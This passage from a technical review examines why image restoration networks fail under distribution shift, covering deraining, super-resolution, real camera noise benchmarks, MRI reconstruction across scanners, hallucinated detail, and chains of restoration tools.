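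SRCNN, an early and shallow network, didn't separate the degradations. SRResNet, a deeper one, did so only if it had a connection that added the input image to the output. That connection leaves the network to compute only the difference between input and output, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this removes most of the scene content from its features. Networks with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish restored images from real ones, separated the degradations with or without the connection. The separation also grew with training. Over 700,000 iterations, SRResNet's index rose from 0 to 592, while its score on clean images improved by 2.87 dB.

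The argument that networks overfit the degradation is based on experiments that changed the training data. When noisy images were added to SRGAN's training set, the clean and noisy clusters largely merged. Another network, RRDBNet, had an index of 322 after training on clean images. It scored 24.89 dB on clean test images, 21.40 dB on blurred ones and 17.80 dB on noisy ones. When its training data included blur and noise, the index fell to 14. Liu and colleagues conclude that restoration networks fit the distribution of degradations in their training data, not the distribution of natural images. They also propose the index as a rough test of generalization that needs no clean reference images.

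The clusters are not strong enough evidence for the conclusion. They show that a network's features contain information about the damage, but a good denoiser also needs that information to determine how much noise to remove. In another experiment, the team fed features from a trained SRGAN into RRDBNet as a guide to the damage, and RRDBNet's results on damaged images improved. So information about the damage can help if the network has trained on that damage and can use the information. The index could also mislead, because SRCNN, or SRResNet without the extra connection, would score well on it although their training on clean images included no noise removal.

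In 2024, Kong and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, repeated the idea in a weaker form, saying that such representations "often" mean a decline in generalization.

### Whether a network learns the rain or the background

Gu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Networks are Slacking Off*, looked for the cause in the training process. Rain suits this question because a synthetic rainy image is the sum of a background B and a layer of streaks R (O = B + R), so researchers can vary the two independently. The team trained three types of network on streaks from one drawing program and tested them on streaks from another. The two kinds of rain look similar to a person.

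PSNR would be a poor measure here, because a network that changes nothing reproduces most of the background perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore measured how far the output moved from the rainy input inside the streaks, counting a larger change as better removal, and how far it was from the clean background everywhere else. Even a wrong change to a streak can raise the removal score, so that score has to be read together with the background error and the pictures.

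One experiment kept the rain in the training data fixed and varied the number of background patches, each 128×128 pixels. Networks trained on only 8 patches removed much of the unfamiliar rain. Those trained on 256 removed little of it, and increasing the number from 1,024 to 30,000 made little difference. The pattern held for all three networks and for faces, natural scenes, comics and buildings. Within each image category, every model was tested on the same images, so differences in image difficulty can't explain the pattern.

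Gu and colleagues attribute the result to whether the streaks or the backgrounds are easier to learn. A network can reduce its training error by learning what the streaks look like and removing them, or by learning what the backgrounds look like and reproducing them. With thousands of varied backgrounds, the streaks are easier to learn, so the network recognizes only the streaks it was trained on and leaves others in place. The backgrounds are easier to learn when there are only 8 of them, and the network then removes whatever doesn't belong to them.

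Bayes' rule from the previous section gives much the same explanation. The network trains on thousands of backgrounds, so it learns a broad p(x), under which a bright line could well be part of the scene. Because the training rain is uniform, the network also learns a narrow p(y | x), under which rain has only one look. Leaving an unfamiliar streak in place is then close to the best answer that the training data support.

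If this is right, more varied training rain should let a network cope with more backgrounds. Hu, You and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models*, an extension of the 2023 study, report the points at which rain removal fails:

| Training rain | Streak width (pixels) | Streak length (pixels) | Angle | Removal fails at about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
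| Small range | 5 | 30–31 | ±5° | 16 patches |
| Medium range | 5–9 | 20–40 | ±30° | 64 patches |
| Large range | 1–9 | 5–60 | ±70° | more than 512 patches |

The order matched the prediction. But with 30,000 patches, the networks failed whichever of the three ranges they were trained on. Even the large range contains only streaks from a single program, so varying their size and angle only delayed the failure.

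In the later study, Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the backgrounds relative to the rain. They built three training sets of 10,000 images each, with low, medium and high sharpness. The network trained on the least sharp images removed unfamiliar rain best at every stage of training. Because the sets were the same size, the number of images can't explain the difference, and the earlier study shouldn't be read as showing that less data is better. As training continued, the network trained on the least sharp images reconstructed backgrounds more sharply but left more of the unfamiliar rain.

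This limits how far engineers can use the trick. Gu and colleagues say that 256 patches are enough for a network to reconstruct most image content. At that number, a network trained on medium-range rain has largely lost the ability to remove rain, while one trained on large-range rain keeps it. Simple backgrounds therefore seem useful mainly when the damage is varied.

The deraining experiments offer an explanation for what Liu and colleagues saw. If damage is easier to learn than content, a network's features will describe the damage. The fit isn't exact, because SRGAN's features separated noise and blur that it had never been trained to remove, while the deraining networks were trained on rain and failed on a different kind of rain. Still, on both accounts, more varied damage in training should help. In the experiments, this variety merged SRGAN's clusters and moved the point at which rain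 removal failed.

### Training on more varied damage

BSRGAN and Real-ESRGAN, two super-resolution systems from 2021, apply this remedy on a large scale by randomizing the damage in their training images. BSRGAN applies blur, downsampling and noise to a clean image in a shuffled order, choosing the blur's shape, the downsampling method and the noise strength at random. It may also add simulated camera noise and JPEG compression before saving the result as a JPEG.

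Real-ESRGAN keeps a more regular order but goes through it twice:

1. Blur the image with a randomly chosen kernel.
2. Enlarge or shrink it.
3. Add noise.
4. Compress it as a JPEG.
5. Repeat these steps with new random settings, and add a filter that produces the ringing often seen around sharp edges.

The repetition imitates a picture that someone has taken, edited, uploaded and downloaded again. The network trains on many simulated histories, but none includes a restoration network. The training data therefore lacks the smoothing or invented texture that a denoiser leaves in a middle state, unless blur and noise happen to resemble it. Co-training, covered with the experiments on chains, uses real middle states. Kong and colleagues also point out that neither system handles wider mixtures, such as noise with rain.

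A hand-written recipe for damaging images can produce only the damage its designers thought of. *GenDeg* (Rajagopalan, Nair and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps, to add the damage. The model receives a clean picture, a text description such as a street "in hazy conditions", and two numbers, the average strength of the damage and how unevenly it is spread over the picture. Without these numbers, the model tended to produce extremes, such as very thick haze. The researchers drew the numbers from the values found in existing datasets and discarded poor results.

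In this way they made about 550,000 damaged images from 120,000 clean ones, covering haze, rain, snow, raindrops, motion blur and low light. They trained five restoration models with and without these images and tested them on datasets not used to train either the generator or the restoration models. The table gives average LPIPS scores on those datasets for one of the five models, which is based on a Swin transformer. Lower scores are better.

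| Training data | LPIPS on unseen datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Existing datasets | 0.211 |
| Generated images only | 0.207 |
| Both | 0.169 |

Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 generated images. The gain also varied greatly with the type of degradation. On O-Haze, a set of real hazy scenes, all five models improved by 0.040 to 0.173. On a set of real rainy scenes they improved by only 0.004 to 0.027, and results on motion blur barely changed on average. Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute the motion blur result to the many real examples in the existing data.

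These tests are out-of-distribution in a milder sense than those of He and colleagues, because each model had trained on haze and the new dataset contained another kind of haze. The generated images added both scenes and damage, so we can't tell which helped. No model had trained on the new datasets, so we also can't tell how much of the error caused by the shift the extra images removed. The extra images do reduce the error on the same test images, which is good evidence that broader training helps.

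### What breadth costs on the original task

Broader training can weaken a model on its original task, but Guo and colleagues found that the loss was modest. A network trained on squares of many sizes and positions scored 31.50 dB on the centred 20×20 square, 0.77 dB below the specialist. That loss is small compared with the gap of more than 15 dB under shift. DL-Net, which uses the location of the missing square, avoided the loss and scored 32.82 dB.

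Gao and colleagues report the largest loss from retraining. Their deblurring model, ALGNet, originally scored 33.49 dB on deblurring. After they retrained it on rain, snow, haze, blur and noise together, it scored 29.41 dB, a loss of 4.08 dB. When they instead froze the original network and added small modules for the new tasks, it scored 33.18 dB.

Training on more degradations lowered Perceive-IR's score on haze in one set of results and raised it in another. In the scores that He and colleagues collected, a version trained on haze, rain and noise reached 30.87 dB on haze, and adding motion blur and low light to the training lowered this to 28.19 dB. Gao and colleagues added snow and motion blur instead, and the score rose to 34.52 dB. The two teams' training data may differ in other ways too, so low light may not have caused the drop. Training on the extra images from GenDeg did little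 harm to performance on the original datasets. For NAFNet, a convolutional network, LPIPS worsened from 0.074 to 0.077 on rain and improved from 0.190 to 0.171 on haze. The effect of adding degradations depends on the model and its training data, so an engineer has to measure it for each tool.

Dropout and masked training are meant to improve generalization without adding new kinds of damage to the training data. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's features to zero during training, so that the network can't rely on only a few of them. Kong and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed adding dropout layers to super-resolution networks to improve generalization. Masked training hides random parts of the noisy image, so a denoiser has to fill them in from their surroundings and learns more about image content. Both methods fit the diagnosis of the deraining study, since they make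 it harder for a network to succeed by recognizing one pattern of damage. But neither gives a network examples of the damage it will meet, so it would be unwise to treat them as substitutes for broader training.

He and colleagues tested a different form of dropout, which removes information about the task. FIT can take a label that names the damage, and in 30% of training cases they replaced this label with the model's own estimate from the image. This lowered performance by 0.05 dB when labels were correct, but raised it by 0.18 dB when they were wrong and by 0.69 dB, from 30.15 to 30.84, on images with two kinds of damage at once. Wrong labels and mixed damage are likely in a chain where a controlling model has to identify the problem before it calls a tool.

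## Tests on real cameras, scanners and microscopes

The two rain programs in the deraining experiments differ only in how they draw streaks, while two real cameras can differ in sensor, lens, noise and processing at once.

### The Darmstadt photographs

Plötz and Roth built the Darmstadt Noise Dataset to test whether denoisers that do well on artificial noise also do well on real noise. It covers 50 scenes and four consumer cameras, with sensors from 6 mm wide (a phone) to 36 mm wide (a full-frame camera). Each scene has the noisy and nearly clean pictures described earlier. The nearly clean one is taken at a lower sensitivity (ISO) setting with a proportionally longer exposure, so the two should be equally bright.

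They never match exactly, so Plötz and Roth correct for four differences:

1. They mask objects that moved between the shots.
2. They fit a straight line that maps the brightness of the clean picture to that of the noisy one, because neither the amplification nor the exposure time is exact.
3. They estimate how far the camera shifted and move the clean picture by the same amount.
4. They smooth the remaining difference between the pictures and subtract it, which removes the effect of passing clouds and flickering lamps.

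In simulations with a known true image, the clean reference picture scored 43.1 dB against it before correction and 53.7 dB after. The best denoiser tested reached 47.1 dB, so without the corrections the reference would have contained more error than the best denoised pictures.

Real sensor noise depends on brightness because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average has a variance of N, and so a standard deviation of √N. An average of 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10, and an average of 10,000 has one of 100. The brighter pixel is noisier in absolute terms but cleaner relative to its signal. The electronics add some noise of their own, so Plötz and Roth model the variance at brightness y as

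σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

For the full-frame camera at its lowest ISO, β₁ is about 2·10⁻⁵ and β₂ about 10⁻⁸, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise in a white area is then about ten times as strong as in an area 1% as bright. A denoiser that assumes one noise level for the whole picture will be too weak in the bright areas or too strong in the dark ones.

A variance-stabilizing transform reduces this mismatch. For pure photon noise, the transform is roughly a square root, which turns 100 ± 10 into 10 ± 0.5 and 10,000 ± 100 into 100 ± 0.5. The software denoises the transformed image and then reverses the transform.

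Plötz and Roth ran eight denoisers with and without the transform. They also tried denoising before and after converting the raw sensor data to an ordinary colour picture. The table gives average scores in dB. The first two score columns compare raw data with the reference, and the last two compare finished colour pictures.

| Method | Trained to denoise? | Raw | Raw with transform | Transform, denoise, then convert | Convert, then denoise |
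| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM3D | no | 46.63 | 47.14 | 37.95 | 34.61 |
| WNNM | no | 46.29 | 47.10 | 37.97 | 34.44 |
| NCSR | no | 42.86 | 47.06 | 37.85 | 33.81 |
| K-SVD | no | 45.53 | 46.86 | 37.72 | 36.55 |
| EPLL | no | 46.34 | 46.85 | 37.55 | 33.51 |
| FoE | no | 45.77 | 44.11 | 35.97 | 34.49 |
| MLP | yes | 42.70 | 45.70 | 36.83 | 34.14 |
| TNRD | yes | 44.98 | 45.69 | 36.22 | 29.92 |
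| No denoising | – | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 | 29.98 |

BM3D, the 2007 algorithm also used in the super-resolution experiments, stacks similar patches from a picture and filters them together. Researchers had come to consider WNNM, NCSR and TNRD better than BM3D at removing artificial Gaussian noise, but all three did worse than BM3D on the raw Darmstadt pictures.

They didn't all lose for the same reason. NCSR was 3.8 dB behind BM3D on raw data, although nobody had trained it on noisy pictures. With the transform it was only 0.08 dB behind, so its main problem was the assumption of uniform noise. WNNM, K-SVD and EPLL also finished within 0.3 dB of BM3D. The two trained networks, MLP and TNRD, remained more than 1.4 dB behind. (FoE got worse with the transform, probably because Plötz and Roth had already given it a brightness-dependent noise model for the raw data.)

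MLP may have scored low on raw data because all its available versions were for much stronger noise. They were for standard deviations of 10, 25 and 35 on the 0–255 scale, while the noise in the raw pictures averaged about 2.7. This mismatch can't explain TNRD's result, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it to cover the range of real noise levels. They conclude that the trained methods generalize poorly to kinds of noise absent from training. They didn't retrain either network on real camera noise, so the shift gap is unknown.

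The last two columns show how much a denoiser's position in a chain can matter. Conversion includes demosaicking, so it correlates the noise between colours as well as between pixels. BM3D scores 3.3 dB lower when run after conversion than before it. TNRD drops 6.3 dB and ends up slightly below the untouched picture. K-SVD drops only 1.2 dB and is the best method in the last column, so the ranking on raw data is a poor guide to choosing a denoiser for later in the chain.

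### A second test with RENOIR

In *RENOIR*, Anaya and Barbu (2014) ran a similar comparison on 120 low-light scenes, 40 each from a phone, a compact camera and an SLR. They took clean pictures before and after the noisy ones and discarded a scene if the clean pictures differed too much. BM3D again came first, raising the average score from 25.7 to 36.4 dB.

Three methods trained on Gaussian noise reached 35.1 dB (opt-MRF), 34.3 dB (MLP) and 33.8 dB (ARF). Two versions of non-local means, a hand-designed method that averages similar patches, reached 34.3 and 33.6 dB. Opt-MRF, MLP and the weaker version of non-local means had all beaten BM3D on artificial noise, so here too, both trained and hand-designed methods lost an advantage. The comparison wasn't quite even, because BM3D ran in a colour version while the others processed each colour channel separately.

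BM3D did best when set for a noise level of 50, although the three cameras' average noise levels were between 12 and 19. Correlated noise may be the reason, since it is harder to average away than the independent noise that BM3D assumes. Anaya and Barbu also found that a standard way of estimating noise from a single picture gave values about 40% too low in the bright parts of a test scene, and they suspect the same correlations are the cause. A pipeline that sets its denoiser to the estimated noise level could therefore use a setting that is much too weak.

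### Real-noise denoising in 2025 and 2026

Denoisers still don't transfer reliably between cameras. *Learning Joint Denoising, Demosaicing, and Compression* (2025) calls this "a significant challenge" and attributes it to differences in sensors, noise and raw processing. According to the paper, denoisers for finished pictures can transfer between some cameras, but often only if the pictures went through similar processing.

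Training a denoiser on more cameras helps it handle unfamiliar ones. *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* compared denoisers trained for a single camera with generic ones. The single-camera models did better on their own cameras, but the generic models did better on the SIDD phones, which were new to both. If an engineer knows which camera took the pictures, the model trained for it is probably the better choice; otherwise, the generic model is.

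*YOND* (2025) instead converts the new camera's noise into a form the denoiser can handle. It estimates the noise parameters from the raw picture, applies a variance-stabilizing transform and runs a denoiser for Gaussian noise. Its developers trained it only on synthetic data and report good results on unknown cameras. This is close to the transform setting in the Darmstadt test, except that Plötz and Roth measured each camera's noise in a laboratory. But the method needs raw data, because a change of brightness scale can't make the noise independent again once a phone has demosaicked and compressed the picture.

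Finished pictures remain the harder case, so *IDF* (2025) uses them as an out-of-distribution test. It reports better results than earlier denoisers on four collections of phone and SLR photographs, including SIDD. *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) points out that SIDD's colour pictures come from a simplified processing pipeline, so their noise may differ from the noise in a phone's own files. A good SIDD score is therefore weak evidence that a denoiser will work well on JPEGs straight from a phone. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) also tests its SIDD-trained denoisers on other collections, including PolyU and Nam.

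Researchers still use the Darmstadt photographs too. *TM-BSN* (2026) trains a denoiser on SIDD and tests it on them. *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) compares recent raw denoisers on the same photographs. It reports that blotchy, low-frequency noise often remains in dark areas of real pictures, though its own method leaves less.

### Moving MRI methods between knees, brains and scanners

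A good reference image is easier to obtain in MRI. Researchers can take a full scan, discard three quarters of the measurements, reconstruct an image from the rest, and compare it with the image made from all of them. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) used this approach to compare four reconstruction methods in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*.

Two were trained networks: a U-Net, and the stronger VarNet, which also checks its reconstruction against the scanner's measurements. The other two learn nothing from other scans. ConvDecoder fits a new network to each scan and relies on the network's structure to favour plausible images. Sparse reconstruction looks for the image x that minimizes

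‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁

where H breaks the image down into wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes and positions. The first term penalizes disagreement with the measurements, and the second penalizes images that need many strong wavelets. The constant λ sets the balance between them, and researchers choose it by trying values on example scans. ConvDecoder has settings that need tuning in the same way.

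In one experiment, Darestani and colleagues trained or tuned all four methods on knee scans from fastMRI, a large public collection, and tested them on 18 knee scans from Stanford. In another, they trained or tuned the methods on knees and tested them on brains, then did the reverse. All four did worse on the new data, by similar amounts, and the best method before the shift was usually still the best after it.

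This result is evidence against the view that training causes the problem, because the two untrained methods lost about as much SSIM as the trained ones. But the two experiments measure the loss differently. The Stanford experiment compares each method's scores on two sets of scans. The Stanford slices are noisier because they are 0.6 mm thick rather than 3 mm, so every method might score lower even with perfect tuning. The knee–brain experiment uses the same test images to compare methods tuned on the wrong anatomy with methods tuned on the right one, so it measures a shift gap. The four gaps were still similar.

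A later result suggests how large the effect of difficulty can be. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) ran sparse reconstruction on two groups of knee scans that differed in contrast (the setting that determines which tissues look bright), scanner and magnet strength. With λ = 0.01, the better value for the first group, the SSIM was 0.792 on that group and 0.602 on the second. Retuning λ for the second group raised its score to 0.609, so the wrong setting caused only 0.007 of the 0.190 drop, and harder scans caused the rest. The U-Net's shift gaps in the first section, excluding the test on hard scans, were roughly five to ten times as large as that 0.007. However, Lin and Heckel tried only two values of λ on this pair of sources, so the effect of retuning may not be as small for a change from knees to brains.

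Training can't be the only cause, since settings chosen on one kind of scan can also fail on another. Methods with a similar loss of SSIM can still fail in different ways. Networks trained on knees left aliasing (ghostly repeated patterns caused by missing measurements) in some brain images, while sparse reconstruction left it whether or not the data had shifted. Tuning λ takes only a few scans from the new source, while retraining a network usually takes many. Since VarNet generally still outperformed the untrained methods after the shift, replacing it with one of them would probably make the images worse.

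The scores also don't show the effect of frequency resolution, which differs between the Stanford and fastMRI scans. VarNet was particularly sensitive to this difference, so Darestani and colleagues adjusted the resolution by hand before scoring the model, to make the comparison fair. An engineer who connects VarNet to a new scanner without this adjustment can expect a worse result than the published one.

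### Diverse training data for MRI

Lin and Heckel tested whether one network trained on many kinds of MRI scan could replace several specialist networks. They combined knee scans with brain scans, scans with two different contrasts, and scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla magnets. In each case, the joint network did about as well as each specialist network on that specialist's own kind of scan, even when they halved the joint training set to rule out a benefit from its size.

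They then tested networks on kinds of scan absent from training: brains after training on knees, a new contrast, and 3-tesla scans after training at 1.5 tesla. Training on several sources gave better results than training on the best single source, but worse results than training that also included the target data, so it closed only part of the performance gap caused by each shift.

Changing the number of measurements gave a similar result. U-Nets trained at 2×, 4×, 8× or 16× acceleration scored between 0.758 and 0.906 on scans at 3×. One trained on all four scored 0.912, and one trained at 3× itself scored 0.921. Training on all four changed the scores at those accelerations by no more than 0.001.

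For the largest test, Lin and Heckel trained networks on 13 collections totaling 413,000 image slices and tested them on four others. The table shows LPIPS scores for VarNet, where lower is better. The second column gives the score of the better of two networks, one trained only on fastMRI knees and the other only on fastMRI brains. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| New collection | fastMRI only | 13 collections | Trained on the new collection | Share of gap closed |
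| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC-359, brains from the side | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| NYU, knees | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw GRE, brains at 0.3 tesla | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

The CC-359 result is less impressive than it looks because only the viewing direction was new. The 13 training collections included views of CC-359 brains from above and from the front, taken on the same type of scanner with the same contrast. The NYU knees resemble the fastMRI knees, so that test involved little distribution shift.

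The M4Raw result is harder to explain. The training data included brain scans from the same type of 0.3-tesla scanner in three other contrasts, and the GRE contrast from a 3-tesla scanner. The network had therefore trained on both the scanner type and the contrast, but never on the two together. The extra data hardly improved its LPIPS score. On DISTS, a similar measure, it was slightly worse than the network trained only on fastMRI brains (0.179 against 0.174).

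Lin and Heckel found that networks did better on a new collection when its images closely resembled some training images, as measured by CLIP, a general-purpose image model. So diverse data may help mainly because it is more likely to include images similar to those from the new source. The 13 collections were also several times larger than either fastMRI set, so part of the improvement could come from having more data.

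Training for too long can also hurt performance on unfamiliar images. U-Nets trained on one type of brain scan improved on both brains and knees for about 15 passes through the data. After that, they kept improving slightly on brains but got worse on knees, which Lin and Heckel call "distributional overfitting". A developer who checks only the score on familiar data would miss the decline and keep training. Similarly, in the deraining experiment, longer training sharpened the backgrounds but left more unfamiliar rain.

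Fine-tuning can have a similar drawback. When Lin and Heckel further trained the 13-collection network on one of the four new collections, it improved on that collection but did worse on all the other datasets. A tool adapted to one hospital's scanner may therefore be a worse choice for a pipeline that also receives scans from elsewhere.

### Invented and missing structure

A lower score doesn't show whether a restored image is merely blurry or contains something false. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* defines hallucinations as artefacts that come from the learned part of a method rather than from the data. Identifying a hallucination normally requires a reference image.

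MRI researchers can use images from full scans as references. In the 2021 experiments, networks trained on brain scans produced vertical streaks in the lower part of some knee images, and comparison with the full-scan images showed that the streaks were false. Lin and Heckel measured artefacts by subtracting each reference from its reconstruction and computing how strongly the difference varied over short distances. The resulting value is low for smooth brightness errors and high for sharp false edges.

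On the CC-359 brains, VarNet's value was 434 after training on fastMRI knees, 292 after fastMRI brains and 151 after the 13 collections, compared with 117 after training on CC-359 itself. On the M4Raw scans, training on the 13 collections reduced the value from 247 to 199, compared with 139 after training on M4Raw itself. The extra data therefore removed some sharp errors on M4Raw, even though LPIPS barely changed. The measure can't distinguish invented detail from missing detail, because both leave sharp edges in the difference image.

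Real structure can also disappear without any shift. Darestani and colleagues cite a case from the 2019 fastMRI competition in which every network failed to recover a small tear in the meniscus of a knee. Lin and Heckel found little evidence in brain scans that such failures come from a lack of similar abnormalities in the training data. VarNets trained with and without images of disease both had an average SSIM of about 0.948 in the regions of small abnormalities. Lin and Heckel suggest that the networks learn local patterns, which also occur in healthy tissue. Among the cases that both networks reconstructed poorly, which network did better varied from case to case, so the equal averages don't guarantee that a particular abnormality survives. The section on recognition covers whether readers still reach the right diagnosis.

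Microscopists may have no clean reference images for a new specimen. In *Volumetric imaging of fast cellular dynamics with deep learning enhanced bioluminescence microscopy*, researchers wanted to restore images of neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. They couldn't obtain suitable pairs of noisy and clean images, because the neurons produce less of the light-emitting protein than muscles do and the worm's own fluorescence is strong, so they used a network trained on images of muscle.

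To judge whether this was reasonable, they used a second network to measure how different two images are, and typical muscle and neuron inputs were close. This is useful evidence that the neuron images weren't far out-of-distribution, but it concerns only the inputs. For instance, if the restorer had learned to draw continuous muscle fibres, it might fill in a real gap in a nerve fibre, and comparing inputs wouldn't reveal the error.

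*DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae*, describes a network that restores images of the folded inner membranes of mitochondria, and warns that using it on other specimens "may lead to invalid results". Its developers trained ten versions on different training data and found that all gave similar scores, which shows that the restored detail doesn't depend much on the particular training run. But all ten learned from images of mitochondria, so on another kind of specimen they could all invent the same structure. The developers claim that the network is free of hallucinations only under controlled conditions of mitochondrial width, blur and noise.

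Satellite images raise the same difficulty. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) studies a diffusion model that sharpens Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5 metres, so each original pixel covers 16 new ones. Suppose for simplicity that the original pixel's value is the average of those 16. A bright strip 2.5 metres wide along the pixel's left edge then gives the same value as one along its right edge. The model could draw a sharp path on the wrong side, and averaging its output back to 10 metres would still reproduce the input perfectly.

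The diffusion model produces several reconstructions of each input. If the path's position differs between them, the measurements probably don't determine where it is. If its position stays the same, it may still come from the training data, because the same model produced all the reconstructions. This example covers ambiguity on one type of satellite, and doesn't measure how much more false detail a restorer adds when an engineer uses it on another type. Measuring that would require higher-resolution images of the ground the new satellite photographed.

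### Separating the causes

Tests on real data can rarely identify which change caused a failure. The fastMRI and Stanford knee scans differ in scanner manufacturer, slice thickness, resolution and scanning method. In RENOIR, BM3D reached 40.0 dB on the SLR and 32.3 dB on the phone, but each camera photographed its own 40 scenes, so the scores mix the effects of the sensor, the amount of noise and the subject.

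Experiments that hold most of this fixed are more informative. In the Darmstadt test, the transform changed how the noise depended on brightness but left the photographs and denoisers the same, so the change in NCSR's results can be attributed to the noise. Lin and Heckel changed only the number of measurements in their acceleration test. To isolate the effect of a camera or scanner in the same way, researchers would need to photograph the same scenes with several cameras, or scan the same people on several machines, and process all the data identically. Even then, a new sensor could change both the noise and the resolution.

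The right repair depends on why the model failed. A transform may be enough if the noise varies with brightness in an unexpected way, and resampling may be enough if the scanner uses a different resolution. Neither would help if a network trained on knee scans had to reconstruct a brain scan.

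## Experiments on chains of restoration models

In a chain, a restoration model may receive unfamiliar images from another restoration model. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Crafting a Toolchain for Image Restoration by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called a partly processed image the "middle state" and reported that none of their tools could handle it perfectly. They give the example of deblurring, which strengthens an image's noise along with its edges, so the next denoiser may fail to remove the noise.

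The sharpening filter from the first section makes independent noise about 5.4 times as strong. Because it subtracts each pixel's neighbours, it also makes errors at adjacent pixels negatively correlated, at about −0.34. A denoiser trained on the original noise therefore receives noise that differs in both strength and texture. A deblurring network is more selective than this filter, but it can change the noise in the same two ways.

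### RL-Restore and its two remedies

Yu and colleagues built RL-Restore, a system of 12 small tools. Each handles a narrow range of one kind of damage, using a three-layer network for mild damage or an eight-layer network for strong damage.

| Damage | Ranges of the 3-layer tools | Ranges of the 8-layer tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian blur (width) | 0–1.25, 1.25–2.5 | 2.5–3.75, 3.75–5 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0–12.5, 12.5–25 | 25–37.5, 37.5–50 |
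| JPEG compression (quality) | 60–100, 35–60 | 20–35, 10–20 |

A controlling network takes the current image as input and either picks a tool or stops, with a limit of three steps. It is trained with reinforcement learning, and the reward at each step is the change in PSNR.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies for the middle state. First, they added slight noise and JPEG compression to every tool's training images, so that a deblurring tool, for example, also trained on slightly noisy pictures. Second, they fine-tuned the tools jointly. They ran each training image through the chain that the controlling network had chosen, compared the final output with the clean original, and passed the error back through every tool in the chain. Each tool therefore trained on real middle states and was adjusted according to how its output affected the final result.

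The test images had blur, noise and compression, applied in that order. The controlling network had trained only on the moderate level of damage. The table gives PSNR in dB.

| Tools | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 27.52 | 25.91 | 24.81 |
| With slight noise and compression in training | 27.78 | 26.20 | 24.97 |
| With joint fine-tuning as well | 28.04 | 26.45 | 25.20 |

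The first remedy added 0.16 to 0.29 dB and the second another 0.23 to 0.26 dB. Both gains are small but hold at all three levels. Joint fine-tuning also gave the tools 200,000 more training iterations on images with mixed damage. Yu and colleagues didn't give unconnected tools the same extra training, so some of the second gain may come from that training rather than from the chain.

Yu and colleagues also trained two single networks, DnCNN and VDSR, directly on the mixtures. These networks have no middle states between tools. They scored 26.42 and 26.40 dB on moderate damage, almost the same as the co-trained chain. The chain did better on severe damage (25.20 dB against 24.99 and 24.90 dB) and needed about 82% less computation. So once both remedies were in place, middle states reduced restoration quality only slightly for damage that the tools had trained on.

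In a separate test without joint fine-tuning, removing the option to stop early lowered scores by 0.12 to 0.17 dB. The drop was largest on mildly damaged images, where an unnecessary third step is most likely to do harm.

### The order of the tools

Changing the order of the models changes the intermediate images. Zhu and colleagues give two examples from AgenticIR. If a picture has both haze and noise, a dehazing model that runs first fails because of the noise. A deraining model can remove the original streaks from a small, rainy picture, but fails if super-resolution has already enlarged them. AgenticIR's test images need enlarging by a factor of four, which turns a streak 2 pixels wide into one 8 pixels wide. In the deraining experiments described earlier, networks often failed to remove streaks of an unfamiliar size.

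To learn which orders work, Zhu and colleagues applied tools in both orders to images with eight pairs of degradations, using 20 images per pair. Their fine-tuned vision-language model then judged whether each kind of damage had gone. In four of the pairs, both kinds of damage survived less often when their own tool ran first:

| Damage | Failures when its tool ran first | Failures when its tool ran second |
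| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain (with low resolution) | 26% | 63% |
| Low resolution (with rain) | 0% | 2% |
| Rain (with haze) | 5% | 25% |
| Haze (with rain) | 24% | 37% |
| Defocus blur (with JPEG) | 8% | 10% |
| JPEG (with defocus blur) | 31% | 48% |
| Motion blur (with low resolution) | 23% | 31% |
| Low resolution (with motion blur) | 6% | 9% |

We would expect this if tools work better on an original image than on another tool's output. In the other four pairs, the order changed the overall failure rate by at most three percentage points, which means little with 20 images and a model as the judge. The table also shows why a good order can't solve the whole problem. Removing rain before haze works better for the rain, but it leaves haze in 37% of cases instead of 24%.

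GPT-4 then planned an order for each mixture from these results. On the test images, the planned order beat a shuffled one by an average of 0.35 and 0.82 dB in the two groups with two degradations per image, and by 0.29 dB in the group with three. The difference varied widely between mixtures. The planned order was 2.65 dB better for rain and haze but 1.29 dB worse for defocus blur and haze.

The best order can also depend on the metric. For images with both rain and low resolution, removing the rain first gave a worse PSNR than the reverse order (20.42 dB against 21.59 dB) but a better LPIPS (0.305 against 0.380), and the vision-language model detected far less remaining rain.

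### Removing several kinds of damage in one step

Using one model for the whole mixture of degradations also avoids intermediate states. *Hybrid Agents for Image Restoration* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture with motion blur, noise and JPEG compression. Applying three tools in sequence gave 20.75 dB after compression removal, 20.77 dB after denoising and 23.76 dB after deblurring. A single tool trained on mixed damage reached 24.35 dB, which is 0.59 dB higher, but the comparison covers only one image and one order of the tools.

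Li and colleagues also compared two versions of their agent on 14 mixtures of damage. The version limited to single-damage tools had an average PSNR of 19.84 dB, and the version that could also use the mixed-damage tool averaged 24.83 dB. They attribute the gap to error propagation and distribution shift between steps.

Four mixtures with haze or low light account for most of that gap. The second version gained an average of 12.4 dB on those four and 2.0 dB on the other ten. On the mixture of low light and JPEG compression, the single-damage version scored only 7.05 dB, and Li and colleagues report that it failed to brighten such pictures. But their low-light tool reached about 22.6 dB on its own test set, where low light was the only damage.

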